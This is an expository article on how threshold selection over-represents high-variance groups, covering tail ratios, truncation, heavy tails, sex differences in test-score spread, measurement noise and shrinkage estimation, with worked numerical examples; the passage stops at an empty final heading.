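# Threshold selection and the overrepresentation of high-variance distributions

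## The basic terms of selection by a cutoff

Threshold selection means accepting only the members of a population whose scores exceed a set level, called the cutoff. Universities, lenders, animal breeders, drug developers and engineers who train language models all select in this way. When one group's scores vary more than another's, the more variable group can supply most of the members that pass a high cutoff, even if its average is no higher.

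Suppose two groups of 10,000 applicants take the same test, and admission requires a score of 130. Both groups average 100 points, but the standard deviation is 10 points in the first group and 15 in the second. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, about 14 applicants from the first group and about 228 from the second are admitted, so roughly 94% of those admitted come from the more variable group.

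The same effect occurs without any curve. In *An Evolutionary Theory for the Variability Hypothesis*, which models mate choice in animals, Hill (2017) imagines two subpopulations of equal size. Half the members of the first are very desirable and half are not, while every member of the second is middling. A selector who accepts only the top quarter of the whole population will choose only members of the first subpopulation, because the second has no very desirable members.

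### Mean, spread and the normal distribution

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The variance measures spread and is the average of the squared distances of the scores from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation (SD), which is in the same units as the scores. The SD does not determine the shape of a distribution. In another of Hill's examples, a group of six has the values 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. The mean is 3, the squared distances add up to 8, the variance is 8/6 or about 1.33, and the SD is about 1.15. A second group has the values 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, with the same mean and an SD of exactly 1. The two SDs are close, but four members of the first group are exactly at the mean and none of the second are.

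The shape that most worked examples assume is the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. NIST's *Normal Distribution*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives its density, the relative frequency of scores near a value x, as

f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

where μ is the mean and σ the SD. These two numbers fix the whole curve. About 68% of scores lie within one SD of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. Part of the reason for the curve's wide use is the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many observations come out approximately normal whatever the distribution of the single observations (provided, among other things, that their variance is finite). That does not make any given set of scores normal, and NIST advises analysts to test the assumption before they rely on it.

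A tail probability is the chance that one draw from a distribution exceeds a given cutoff. Hill uses the statistical term "survival function" for the proportion of a population above the cutoff. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this proportion depends only on how many standard deviations the cutoff c lies above the mean, z = (c − μ)/σ. No simple formula converts z into a probability, so people look it up in a table or compute it numerically.

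| Cutoff, in SDs above the mean | Tail probability | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 740 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 32,000 |

The cutoff of 130 is three SDs above the first group's mean, because (130 − 100)/10 = 3, and two SDs above the second group's, because (130 − 100)/15 = 2. All 20,000 applicants face the same cutoff, but it is much more extreme relative to the first group. The tail ratio is the second group's tail probability divided by the first's, here about 17.

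### Three selection rules

People use "only the best get in" to describe at least three different procedures. A fixed cutoff holds the required score constant and lets the number of people who pass vary, as when a licensing authority passes every driver who reaches the standard. A fixed selection rate holds the share selected constant and lets the required score vary, as when a college has a set number of places for a given pool of applicants. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) bases its analysis on this difference, and matches the first rule to an eligibility standard and the second to a limit on capacity.

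Suppose an easier test raises every applicant's score in the opening case by five points. If the cutoff stays at 130, the number admitted rises from about 240 to about 540. A college that admits a fixed 1.2% of the pool still admits the same 240 or so people, and its cutoff rises to 135.

A selection rate also needs a stated population. A selector who takes the top 1% within each group gets two cutoffs, about 123 for the first group and about 135 for the second. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) uses "group oblivious" for selection that ranks everybody together and "demographic parity" for selection that takes the same fraction from each group. When places are few, demographic parity requires a higher threshold for the high-variance candidates.

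In best-of-n selection, the selector draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner has to beat the other n − 1 candidates, so the threshold is the highest score among them rather than a preset cutoff, and it tends to rise as n grows. *Common Selection Scenarios*, an online cookbook of selection formulas, notes that being the best of 2 is a far lower threshold than being the best of 1,000. Best-of-n also always produces a winner, however poor the candidates are. Under the other rules, the selector may end up with no one, because every candidate may miss a fixed cutoff, and a selector who wants the top 0.001% but has screened only a few thousand candidates will probably find none.

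Picking the best of each 100 candidates selects a different group from taking the top 1% of the whole pool. Suppose 100,000 candidates are divided at random into 1,000 batches of 100, and the best candidate in each batch wins. Both methods select 1,000 people, but the chance that a batch contains nobody from the pool's top 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. More than a third of the batch winners would therefore fall below the cutoff for the top 1%, while some candidates above it would lose because their batch contained someone better.

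When engineers apply best-of-n to a language model, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the user receives the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a second trained model whose score is used in place of a judgment of quality, usually a human one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes best-of-n as a method applied when the language model is in use, because it leaves that model unchanged.

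The term "rejection sampling" has three meanings. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers use it for best-of-n. Statisticians had already given the name to a procedure that accepts each draw with a calculated probability, so that the accepted draws follow a chosen target distribution. This procedure does not select the highest-scoring draw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term for a training method that generates many answers, ranks them with a reward model, and trains the original model further on the top ones.

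### Truncation

Truncating a distribution means discarding everything on one side of a point. In what breeders call truncation selection, they breed from every animal or plant beyond a threshold and from no others. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* (2013), a draft textbook chapter on the genetics of selection, calls this by far the most common form of artificial selection.

The distribution of the survivors has zero density below the cutoff. Above the cutoff, its density is the original density divided by the tail probability, so that the total is 100%. In the second group of applicants, only 2.28% of the original distribution lies above 130, so the density at each score there increases by a factor of about 44. The relative frequencies of scores above the cutoff do not change, so the ratio of 140s to 150s is the same as before.

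Selection changes almost everything else about the distribution. The second group began with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, but the 228 members who pass the cutoff average 135.6, with an SD of about 5. Their scores no longer form a bell curve. About 57% fall between 130 and 135, and higher scores become increasingly rare. Anyone who took the admitted applicants as typical of the group would overestimate its average and underestimate its spread.

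Truncation also leaves the number of discarded cases unknown. An insurer whose policies carry a deductible (the first part of any loss, which the customer pays) never hears of losses smaller than that amount, so it cannot count them from its claims. Statisticians distinguish truncation from censoring, in which every case has a record but some records show only that the value lay beyond a limit.

### Who passes, and what they are like

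A selector can ask how many members of each group exceed the cutoff and what share of those who pass come from each group. The selector can also ask what those who pass are like, for instance how good they are on average.

In the opening case, 14 applicants pass from the first group and 228 from the second, but the passers' average scores are much closer, at about 132.8 and 135.6 points. Animal breeders routinely distinguish the share selected from the average of those selected, because the share of animals they keep does not by itself determine how much better than average the parents will be. Groen Kennisnet's *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, part of an animal-breeding course, explains that this also depends on the amount of variation. Breeders call the gap between the mean of the selected and the mean of the population the selection differential, S, and divide it by the SD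 to get the selection intensity, i = S/σ. For the first group of applicants, S is 32.8 points and i is about 3.3. For the second, S is 35.6 points and i is about 2.4. The first group's passers are therefore more SDs above their own group's mean, although their average score is lower.

A selector usually cares about the true value behind a score, such as how well an applicant will do the job or whether an answer is correct. Noise is the part of an observed score that does not reflect true value. A bathroom scale that reads half a kilo differently each time someone steps on it is noisy, and so is an exam result that depends on how the candidate slept. Lu and Smits write the assessment as true value plus an error, and separately track the share selected and the mean true value of those selected.

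When scores are noisy, a cutoff does not separate applicants cleanly by true value. An applicant with a true value of 125 who gains seven points by luck scores 132 and gets in, while an applicant with a true value of 133 who loses five points to a headache scores 128 and does not.

Two quantities are independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the other, as with two separate tosses of a coin. If noise is independent of true value, the variance of the scores is the sum of their variances. A true-value SD of 12 and a noise SD of 9 give a score SD of 15, since 144 + 81 = 225. The second group's spread could come from this combination or entirely from differences in true value, and we can't tell which from one round of scores.

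Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Height and shoe size are positively correlated. True value and noise can also be correlated, for example when an examiner overrates candidates who are already strong. Draws are correlated when the candidates share a component that makes them tend to score high or low together. Ten loaves from one batch of dough are correlated draws, because dead yeast would make all ten flat. Suppose each loaf's quality is the sum of a shared part with an SD of 6 and an independent part with an SD of 8. The total variance is 36 + 64 = 100, and the correlation between any two loaves is the shared fraction of that variance, 0.36.

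### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when its tail probability shrinks more slowly than an exponential, so that extreme values are comparatively common. Adult height has a light tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth and firm size are standard examples of heavy tails. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) notes that both often follow power laws, in which the tail probability falls as a fixed power of the cutoff.

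If a quantity has a 1/x³ chance of exceeding any x of 1 or more, one in eight of the values above 10 also exceed 20, and the same fraction of those above 100 also exceed 200. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, only about one in 22,000 of the values above 10 also exceed 20. The tail of a normal distribution falls even faster. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) and *Economic Networks* (2022) both call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than an exponential one, though *Economic Networks* cautions that usage varies. By this definition, the lognormal distribution, which describes a variable whose logarithm is normally distributed, is also heavy-tailed.

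A large SD and a heavy tail are different properties. Both groups of applicants have light tails because both are normal, and a normal distribution with an SD of 1,000 would have one too. A power law whose exponent is below 2 has infinite variance, so a cutoff "three SDs above the mean" has no meaning for it, and the selector must state the cutoff in raw units or as a share of the population.

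## Who passes a fixed cutoff when groups differ in spread

The tail ratio of 17 in the opening case (means of 100, SDs of 10 and 15) holds for one cutoff only. At a cutoff of 110, members of the more variable group pass 1.6 times as often as members of the other. At 120 the ratio is 4, and at 140 it is about 120. Because the ratio grows as the cutoff rises, a difference in spread that hardly matters at an ordinary cutoff can largely determine who passes an extreme one.

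### The tail ratio of two normal groups

Call the less variable group A and the more variable group B, and write t for the cutoff. Let Q(z) be the chance that a draw from a normal distribution lies more than z SDs above its mean. The tail ratio of B to A is

R(t) = Q((t − μB)/σB) / Q((t − μA)/σA).

Hill and Fox (2022) define the tail ratio in the same way in *Extreme Tail Ratios and Overrepresentation among Subpopulations with Normal Distributions* and point out that it often matters more than a comparison of averages. The ratio compares fractions, so group sizes do not affect it.

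For high cutoffs, Q has a good approximation. Start at z on the standard bell curve (mean 0, SD 1) and move a distance u to the right. The height of the curve falls by a factor of exp(−zu − u²/2). When z is large, the curve drops almost to nothing before the u²/2 term matters, so the factor is close to exp(−zu), and the total area under exp(−zu) from u = 0 onwards is 1/z. The tail probability is therefore roughly the height of the curve at z, divided by z:

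Q(z) ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

If both means are zero, z is t/σA for group A and t/σB for group B. Dividing B's approximation by A's cancels t and √(2π) and leaves

R(t) ≈ (σB/σA) · exp[(t²/2)(1/σA² − 1/σB²)].

If the SDs are 1 and 1.2, the bracketed variance term is 1 − 0.694 = 0.306. At a cutoff of 3, the exponent is 4.5 × 0.306, or about 1.375, so the approximate ratio is 1.2 × e^1.375 ≈ 4.7. The exact ratio is 4.6.

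| Cutoff | Share of A above | Share of B above | Tail ratio | Approximation | B's share of those above, if B is 10% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 4.78% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.621% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.043% | 13.5 | 13.8 | 60% |

The approximation is about 10% too high at a cutoff of 1 and only 2% too high at 4. Because the exponent contains the square of the cutoff, each equal increase in the cutoff multiplies the ratio by more than the last. Going from 2 to 3 multiplies it by 2.2, and going from 3 to 4 multiplies it by 2.9. Hill and Fox prove that when two normal distributions have different variances, the ratio of the more variable one's tail to the other's grows without limit as the cutoff rises, whatever the means. They extend the result to any finite number of normal groups. As the cutoff rises,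 the group with the largest variance comes to make up nearly everyone above it. If several groups tie for the largest variance, the one among them with the highest mean does.

The last column of the table covers the case where B, the more variable group, has 100 of the pool's 1,000 members. The odds that a passer belongs to B are the odds in the pool, 1 to 9, multiplied by the tail ratio. At a cutoff of 3, the odds are 4.6 to 9, so B supplies about a third of the expected passers. At a cutoff of 4, they are 13.5 to 9, so B supplies 60%.

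These are shares of expected numbers, which are very small. On average, such a pool contains 1.2 members of A and 0.6 members of B above 3, and more than half of such pools contain no member of B above that cutoff. About 93% of pools contain nobody above 4. Only a selector who screened many pools would see the 60% share.

### A variable group with a lower mean

Suppose group B is more variable but also worse on average. The two groups pass at the same rate when the cutoff lies equally many SDs above each group's own mean, that is, when (t − μA)/σA = (t − μB)/σB. Solving for t gives the crossing cutoff:

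t* = (μAσB − μBσA) / (σB − σA).

Above t*, B passes more often than A, and below it A passes more often.

If A has a mean of 100 and an SD of 10, and B has a mean of 97 and an SD of 12, then t* = (1,200 − 970)/2 = 115. This cutoff is 1.5 of each group's own SDs above its mean, so 6.7% of each group exceeds it. At a cutoff of 110, 15.9% of A passes, compared with 13.9% of B. At 130, 0.30% of B passes, compared with 0.135% of A, a ratio of 2.2. If both means were 100, that ratio would be 4.6, so B's three-point deficit roughly halves its advantage at 130.

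The crossing cutoff can also lie too far out to matter. Rearranging the formula shows that t* lies (μA − μB)/(σB − σA) of A's SDs above A's mean. In the example this is 3/2, or 1.5. If B's SD were 10.5 instead of 12, it would be 3/0.5, or 6, and the crossing would come at 160, a score that about one member of A in a billion exceeds. The theorem would still be true, but hardly any real selection would use a cutoff that high. Fox and Hill (2021) similarly point out in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits* that calculations six or seven SDs out mean nothing for human populations of the present size.

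Fox and Hill also give a formula for the score at which the two density curves cross. For one group with a mean of 100 and an SD of 10 and another with a mean of 101 and an SD of 11, the upper crossing is at about 107, and they conclude that the second group is overrepresented above it. This is correct but understates the range. The groups pass at equal rates at the crossing cutoff, which is 90 here, one SD below each mean, so the second group passes more often at any cutoff above 90. The density formula gives the point above which the second group is more common at each exact score, but a selector with a cutoff needs to count everyone above it. At a cutoff of 130, the tail ratio is 3.1, although the groups differ by only one point in both mean and SD.

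### Where the rule fails

The more variable group's advantage reverses when the cutoff is lenient. If groups A and B have equal means and SDs of 1 and 1.2, a cutoff one unit below the mean passes 84% of A and 80% of B. A cutoff at the mean passes half of each group. When the means differ, the reversal comes at t* rather than at either mean. In Hill's mate-choice model, too, an undemanding sex favours the less variable of the two subpopulations.

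Among those who pass, the reversal is much weaker than the original effect. B's pass rate is never more than about 5% below A's, because nearly everyone passes a low cutoff. Among those who fail, the effect is as large as the original, and members of B fall below −2, −3 and −4 about 2.1, 4.6 and 13.5 times as often as members of A. An employer who dismisses only the very worst performers will therefore dismiss a disproportionate number from the more variable group.

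If the selector takes the same share of each group, the overrepresentation disappears. Taking the top 1% of 900 members of A and the top 1% of 100 members of B gives nine people from A and one from B. B's cutoff is higher than A's (2.79 against 2.33), which excludes the 1.6% of B who score between the two. If the selector instead takes the top 1% of the whole pool, everyone faces the same cutoff of about 2.39, and B supplies 23% of those selected.

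Tail shape is a more serious problem, because a selector who knows only the means and SDs cannot detect it. The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back, meeting in a sharp peak at the mean. If its mean is 0 and its SD is 1, the chance of exceeding a positive cutoff t is ½·exp(−√2·t). A normal group with the same mean and an SD of 1.2 has a larger share above a cutoff of 2 (4.8% against 3.0%). The Laplace group overtakes it at about 2.8, and its share above 4 is four times as large (0.175% against 0.043%), although its SD is smaller. The Laplace distribution does not even have a heavy tail by the definition given earlier, since its tail falls exactly as fast as an exponential.

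Tail shape also determines how fast the ratio grows. Two Laplace distributions with SDs of 1 and 1.2 give ratios of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.6 at cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4, compared with 2.1, 4.6 and 13.5 for normal distributions with the same SDs. For some shapes the ratio levels off. Hill and Fox use the example of the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has tails so heavy that its mean and variance do not exist. When one Cauchy distribution is twice as wide as another, the ratio approaches 2 as the cutoff rises. A normal curve that fits the middle of the data well can therefore give a badly wrong tail ratio at four SDs.

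### Boys' and girls' test scores

The best-known and most disputed application of the tail ratio is to school tests. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) compares boys and girls on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of pupils. Wainer prefers it to college entrance exams because pupils do not choose whether to enter. His table covers 19 sets of results in mathematics, science, reading, geography and US history between 1990 and 2005. Boys had a larger SD than girls in every set, by 3 to 9%, whether their average was higher or lower.

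If boys' and girls' scores had equal means and normal tails, a boys' SD 3% larger than the girls' would put about 1.3 boys for every girl above a cutoff three SDs over the girls' mean, and one 9% larger would put about 2.2 there. Wainer recalls that about twice as many males as females received National Merit Scholarships and other highly competitive awards. An SD ratio of 1.08 would produce a tail ratio of 2 at three SDs, so the sex difference in the spread of NAEP scores is about large enough to account for such a gap. It may not be the reason, though, since award candidates are not a random sample and the means may differ too.

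The table gives SDs in whole points, and they are mostly between 33 and 38, so one point is about 3%. If the table shows a male SD of 35 and a female SD of 34, the true SDs could be practically equal or differ by nearly 6%. The consistent direction of the difference across 19 comparisons is better evidence than any single ratio.

**Unequal means.** In NAEP reading in 2005, boys averaged 257 with an SD of 35, and girls averaged 267 with an SD of 34. If scores followed normal curves with these figures, the crossing cutoff, above which boys would outnumber girls, would be 607 points. That is ten SDs above the girls' mean and far above any pupil's score. Among pupils more than three SDs above the girls' mean, there would be about two girls for every boy, despite the boys' larger spread. Among those more than two SDs below the girls' mean, boys would outnumber girls by about 2.1 to 1.

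In mathematics the means often differ in the other direction. IEA (2024), the association that runs the international TIMSS tests, reports averages of 508 for boys and 498 for girls in fourth-grade mathematics in 2023. The scale was designed to have an SD of 100, so the gap is about a tenth of an SD. With equal spreads, a lead of that size produces a tail ratio of about 1.4 at three SDs, roughly what an SD 3.5% larger would produce with equal means. Small differences in mean and in spread can therefore have similar, non-negligible effects at the top.

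Results from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, show a difference in average combined with a difference in spread. *Sex Differences in Mathematics and Reading Achievement Are Inversely Related*, which covers ten years of data, reports that boys led in mathematics by 10 to 11 points on average. The lead was close to zero among the weakest pupils and about 20 points among the strongest. An average lead of 10 points and a standard deviation five or six points larger for boys would produce roughly this pattern.

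*Gender differences in individual variation in academic grades fail to fit expected patterns for STEM*, a meta-analysis of teacher-assigned grades, found that girls' grades vary less than boys'. Rose O'Dea describes a simulation based on its estimates in an article for the World Economic Forum (2018). In science and mathematics subjects, the top 10% of the simulated class contains equal numbers of girls and boys, even though boys' grades are 7.6% more variable. This can happen because girls also get higher average grades, which raises the crossing cutoff. If the 7.6% refers to the SD, a lead for girls of about a tenth of an SD is enough to place the crossing at the top tenth. O'Dea concludes that the difference in variability cannot directly explain why fewer women choose mathematics-heavy degrees, since being in the top 20% is good enough for a highly ranked university. The argument is sound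 for a cutoff at that level, but at a cutoff of one in a thousand the same normal curves would put more boys than girls above the line.

**Non-normal tails.** Test designers choose the scale for reporting scores, and Fox and Hill note that the designers of the SAT, the US college entrance test, made its scores approximately normal. Stretching part of the scale changes both groups' SDs, and may change their ratio, but it doesn't change how people rank. If enough people reach a cutoff, counting the boys and girls above it is therefore more reliable than projecting those counts from the two groups' SDs.

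In counts that Fox and Hill reproduce for about 1.8 million students who took the 2016 SAT, 7.6% of the males and 5.2% of the females scored from 1400 to 1600, a ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell below 1 in the middle of the range and rose to 1.78 in the lowest band, from 400 to 590. A larger male spread would put a higher proportion of males at both ends, but spread alone probably doesn't explain the ratio in the top band. Arden and Hill (2021), in *Fundamental Errors in Kane and Mertz's Alleged Debunking of Greater Male Variability*, report that male variance on the mathematics part of the SAT was 9 to 22% larger than female variance in every year from 1987 to 2006, with an average of about 14%. If the means were equal, a variance 14% larger, or an SD about 7% larger, would give a ratio of only about 1.24 at the 1400 cutoff, so some of the observed 1.45 must have another source, such as a higher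 male mean. More females than males took the test, and students who choose to take an entrance exam may differ from those who do not.

In a 2012 paper, Jonathan Kane and Janet Mertz analyzed mathematics scores from many countries and argued against the hypothesis that males are generally more variable. They reasoned that if the hypothesis were true, the ratio of male to female variance would be above 1 and similar in every country. Scientific American reported that the ratio in their data ranged from 0.91 to 1.52.

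Arden and Hill reply that this does not follow, because males can be more variable overall without being more variable in every country. Their counterexample has two countries of equal size, and each sex has the same average score in both. Men's variance is 5 in the first country and 1 in the second, while women's is 1 and 2, so the male-to-female variance ratios are 5 and 0.5. Pooling the countries gives men a variance of 3 and women a variance of 1.5, for a ratio of 2. Arden and Hill add that in Kane and Mertz's own data, male variance was 8% larger than female variance worldwide.

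Arden and Hill's logic is right, but their reply defends only a modest form of the hypothesis, that males are more variable on the whole and for many traits. Predicting the tail ratio for a particular country or test requires the local figures. If means were equal and tails normal, a variance ratio of 1.52 (an SD ratio of 1.23) would give a tail ratio of about 5.5 three SDs out, while a variance ratio of 0.91 would put girls in the majority there. Some of the variation between countries comes from chance. In a random sample of 2,000 boys and 2,000 girls from one country, the estimated variance ratio has a standard error of about 0.045, and sampling whole classes makes it larger. If the true ratio were 1.0, chance could easily produce an estimate of 0.95, but hardly one of 1.52.

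The difference in spread also depends on the subject tested. *Sex differences in variability*, a meta-analysis of results from more than 26 million Italian children in three school grades, found boys more variable in mathematics, especially in more developed regions, but found no clear pattern in reading. The NAEP figures, by contrast, show a larger male SD in reading in all six years that Wainer lists.

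The tail ratio is the same whether biology, upbringing or the design of the test produced the difference in spread. Wainer offers a partly genetic explanation. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one. If a trait depended only on genes on the X chromosome, and a woman's value were the average of two independent contributions, the male SD would be √2 times the female SD, or about 40% larger. The NAEP differences are below 10%. Wainer gives several reasons for the gap: people tend to choose similar partners, so the two contributions are not independent; not every cell uses both chromosomes; and many influences on performance have nothing to do with the X chromosome. He also thinks that socialisation and different expectations must play a major part. Still, he considers it likely that, for some skills, perhaps 10% extra variability in men originated on the X chromosome. The NAEP figures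 give this little support, because an explanation with so many adjustments could fit almost any difference between zero and 40%.

Mertz, by contrast, took the variation between countries as a sign that most of the difference is social. Arden and Hill object that populations also differ genetically, so the variation alone cannot separate the two causes. The meta-analysis of grades found that the gap in variability was already present in childhood and had not noticeably changed between 1931 and 2013. This counts against explanations that depend on recent changes in schooling, but it does not show that the cause is biological, because children grow up in a society from birth. The cause does not affect how many boys and girls exceed a cutoff today, but it matters for predicting whether the same ratio will hold in another country or a generation from now.

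### Why people look to the mean

Wainer remarks that observers used to treat the surplus of males among top scorers as evidence of a difference in average intelligence. Experiments suggest that this habit is general. In *Distribution neglect in performance evaluations*, Awtrey, Thornley and colleagues (2021) report five studies, including laboratory experiments and one study of archival records, in which decision makers often failed to consider variability and skew (lopsidedness) when they judged performance. When participants in one study explained why one group had more elite achievers than another, they overwhelmingly cited a difference in means rather than in variability. They did so even when the researchers had given them the complete distributions and summary statistics, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

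The mistake leads to wrong predictions at other cutoffs. In the opening case, the second group of applicants passes 130 about 17 times as often as the first. Someone who knows this and assumes that both groups have an SD of 10 will infer that the second group averages 110. They will then expect 84% of that group to exceed 100, when 50% do, and about 13 of its 10,000 members to score below 80, when about 910 do. A count at a second, lower cutoff would have exposed the error.

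## Whether the spread is real difference or noise

A group's scores may vary widely because its members really differ, or because the test measures them badly. Both produce the same surplus of members above a high cutoff, but they have opposite implications for how good those members are.

### One set of scores with two explanations

Suppose the true values in groups A and B have the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. An accurate test adds noise with an SD of 0.5 to A's scores, and a cruder test adds noise with an SD of 1.5 to B's. In both groups, the noise is normally distributed, averages zero, and is independent of true value. The variances add, so the scores have an SD of √1.25, about 1.12, in A and √3.25, about 1.80, in B. A cutoff of 2.5 passes 1.27% of A and 8.28% of B, a tail ratio of about 6.5.

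B's passers are much weaker than A's, with true values averaging about 1.0 compared with 2.3. Lu and Smits use a standard formula for this average, which holds when true value and noise are both normal. Under this formula, the passers' average true value exceeds the group mean by the SD of true values, times the selection intensity, times the correlation between score and true value. The selection intensity is 2.58 in A and 1.84 in B, and the correlations are 0.89 and 0.55.

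If each group has 10,000 members, about 62 in each have a true value above the cutoff of 2.5. The accurate test passes 127 members of A, including 44 of those 62. The cruder test passes 828 members of B, more than six times as many, but only 36 of them have a true value above the cutoff.

Now suppose that both tests are perfectly accurate and that the true values have SDs of 1.12 in A and 1.80 in B. The scores have the same distributions as before, so the pass rates and the tail ratio do not change, but the passers' true values now average 2.9 in A and 3.3 in B. A selector looking for the best people should prefer B's passers in this case and A's in the previous one, but cannot tell from the scores which case applies.

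### Small samples as a source of noise

Many scores are averages, such as a school's mean test result or a county's death rate, and an average of few observations is noisier than an average of many. The sum of n independent observations, each with an SD of σ, has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The SD of the average is therefore σ/√n, so an average over 25 pupils is four times as noisy as an average over 400.

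Wainer calls this de Moivre's equation, after the mathematician who derived it in 1730, and considers it the most dangerous equation not to know. His oldest example is the trial of the pyx, a test of English coins that began in 1150. Officials weighed perhaps 100 coins together and allowed the batch to be off by one part in 400, the same proportion as for a single coin. But when errors are independent, the total error of 100 coins has only ten times the spread of one coin's error, so the allowance was ten times too large. Someone at the mint could collect the heavy coins, melt them down and keep the surplus gold, and the batch would still pass.

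The US counties with the lowest tenth of kidney-cancer rates and those with the highest tenth are both mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other. Wainer notes that a reader could easily credit the low rates to clean air and fresh food. The counties in both groups have small populations.

Large counties have about 5 cases per 100,000 people in Wainer's data. If that were the true annual rate everywhere, a county of 10,000 people would expect half a case a year. It would record none in about 61% of years, and in the others its rate would be at least 10 per 100,000, double the true rate. A county of a million would expect 50 cases and would usually record a rate between 3.5 and 6.5. So small counties would fill both ends of the ranking even if everyone faced the same risk.

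In the 1990s, several foundations began paying for smaller schools, partly because small schools were unusually common among the top performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined this pattern using fifth-grade results from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, compared with about 1.5 expected if size made no difference. The probability of getting six or more by chance is less than 1%. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest. Looking only at the top scorers would therefore suggest that small schools had an advantage, even though they were more overrepresented among the lowest scorers.

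The best-fit line through the fifth-grade results is almost flat, so school size had no visible effect on the average. In the eleventh grade, small schools were again overrepresented at both extremes, but larger schools did better on average. Wainer suggests that larger high schools can offer more courses and more specialised teachers. The Gates Foundation, a leading funder of small schools, announced in 2005 that it was moving away from converting large high schools into smaller ones. Wainer's data count against the claim that small schools raise achievement, which was only one of the arguments for them.

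**Cities.** Another of Wainer's examples is weaker. An insurance company ranked the 200 largest US cities by the average number of years between a driver's accidents, and none of the ten largest cities was among the ten safest or the ten least safe. Wainer attributes this to sample size. But even if size had no effect on the ranking, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the ten largest cities appeared in either group. The samples are also probably too large for noise to matter much. Suppose the insurer had 10,000 customers in a city, each with an accident about once in ten years. It would record about 1,000 accidents a year, with a sampling error of about 3%. The actual averages ranged from 5.0 to 14.3 years, so most of the spread must be real, perhaps because of differences in traffic.

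### Measuring how much is noise

A group that is overrepresented at both ends of a ranking is more variable, but the extra variation may not be noise. Small schools each depend on a handful of teachers, so their true quality may also vary more than that of large schools. Two kinds of evidence can distinguish real differences from noise.

If we know how many observations each average is based on, we can subtract the variance expected from noise. Suppose pupils' scores within a school have an SD of 100, and the average scores of schools with 25 tested pupils have an SD of 36. Sampling alone would give those averages an SD of 100/√25 = 20, or a variance of 400. The total variance is 36² = 1,296, so noise accounts for just under a third of it. The remaining 896 comes from real differences between schools, which have an SD of about 30.

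The other method is to measure everyone again. If the noise in the two rounds is independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability, which is the share of the score variance that comes from true value. In the opening example it is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for A and 1/3.25 ≈ 0.31 for B. If the spread were entirely real, it would be 1 for both groups. The difference would also show up among the passers alone, whose average score would fall on the retest from 2.9 to 2.3 in A and from 3.3 to 1.0 in B.

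Retesting detects only the noise that changes between rounds. If a test overrates the same people every time, for example because it rewards familiarity with its format, the error looks like true value.

### Shrinkage toward the group mean

Once the reliability is known, a selector can correct each score by moving it toward the group mean, μ. This correction is called shrinkage. Let k be the fraction of a score's distance from the mean that the selector keeps, so that

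estimated true value = μ + k(score − μ).

Choosing k involves a trade-off. A small k removes much of the noise but also flattens real differences. Let τ be the SD of true values and s the SD of the noise. The average squared error of the estimate is then (1 − k)²τ² + k²s². The first term comes from flattening real differences, the second from the noise that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives (1 − k)τ² = ks², and therefore

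k = τ²/(τ² + s²),

which is the reliability. When true values and noise are normal, no other formula based on the score, whether a straight line or a curve, has a smaller average squared error.

For a score of 3, the estimated true value is 2.4 in A but only about 0.9 in B. Using these estimates instead of the raw scores reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.5 to about 0.45 in A and from 1.5 to about 0.83 in B, so the correction matters much more for the noisy group.

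The correction also applies to the applicants in the report's opening case. The second group's 228 passers had an average score of 135.6. If that group's score SD of 15 comes from a true-value SD of 12 and a noise SD of 9, the reliability is 144/225 = 0.64 and the passers' true values average only 122.8. If the first group's scores contain no noise, the true values of its 14 passers average 132.8, which is ten points higher even though the second group's true values are more spread out.

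Wainer calls the formula Kelley's equation and gives examples of people overlooking it. When small hospitals win praise for an outstanding year and then slip back toward the average, observers look for a cause, such as fame having overloaded the staff. Horace Secrist's book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* made the same mistake with companies, treating their return toward the average as an economic force. Shrinkage predicts some return even if the hospital or company hasn't changed.

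For an average of n observations, the noise variance is σ²/n and k becomes n/(n + σ²/τ²), so estimates from small samples shrink most. Shrinking a rate works like adding imaginary people and cases to the data. Suppose the evidence from all counties is equivalent to adding 40,000 people with 2 cases among them, a rate of 5 per 100,000, to each county's data. A county of 10,000 people with no cases then gets an estimate of 2/50,000, or 4 per 100,000, instead of its raw rate of 0. With one case, its estimate would be 6 instead of 10. For a county of a million people with 70 cases, the estimate moves only from 7.0 to 6.9.

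Crime statistics from Norwegian towns show the same pattern. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) finds that shrinkage nearly doubles the information behind the smallest towns' estimates and makes no practical difference to large towns. For Hasvik, a small village in the far north, the official rate lies outside the model's credible range. The paper cautions that the added information is only as good as its relevance to the town. If remote fishing villages really differ from other towns, pulling their rates toward a national average will hide the difference.

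### When shrinkage creates the opposite problem

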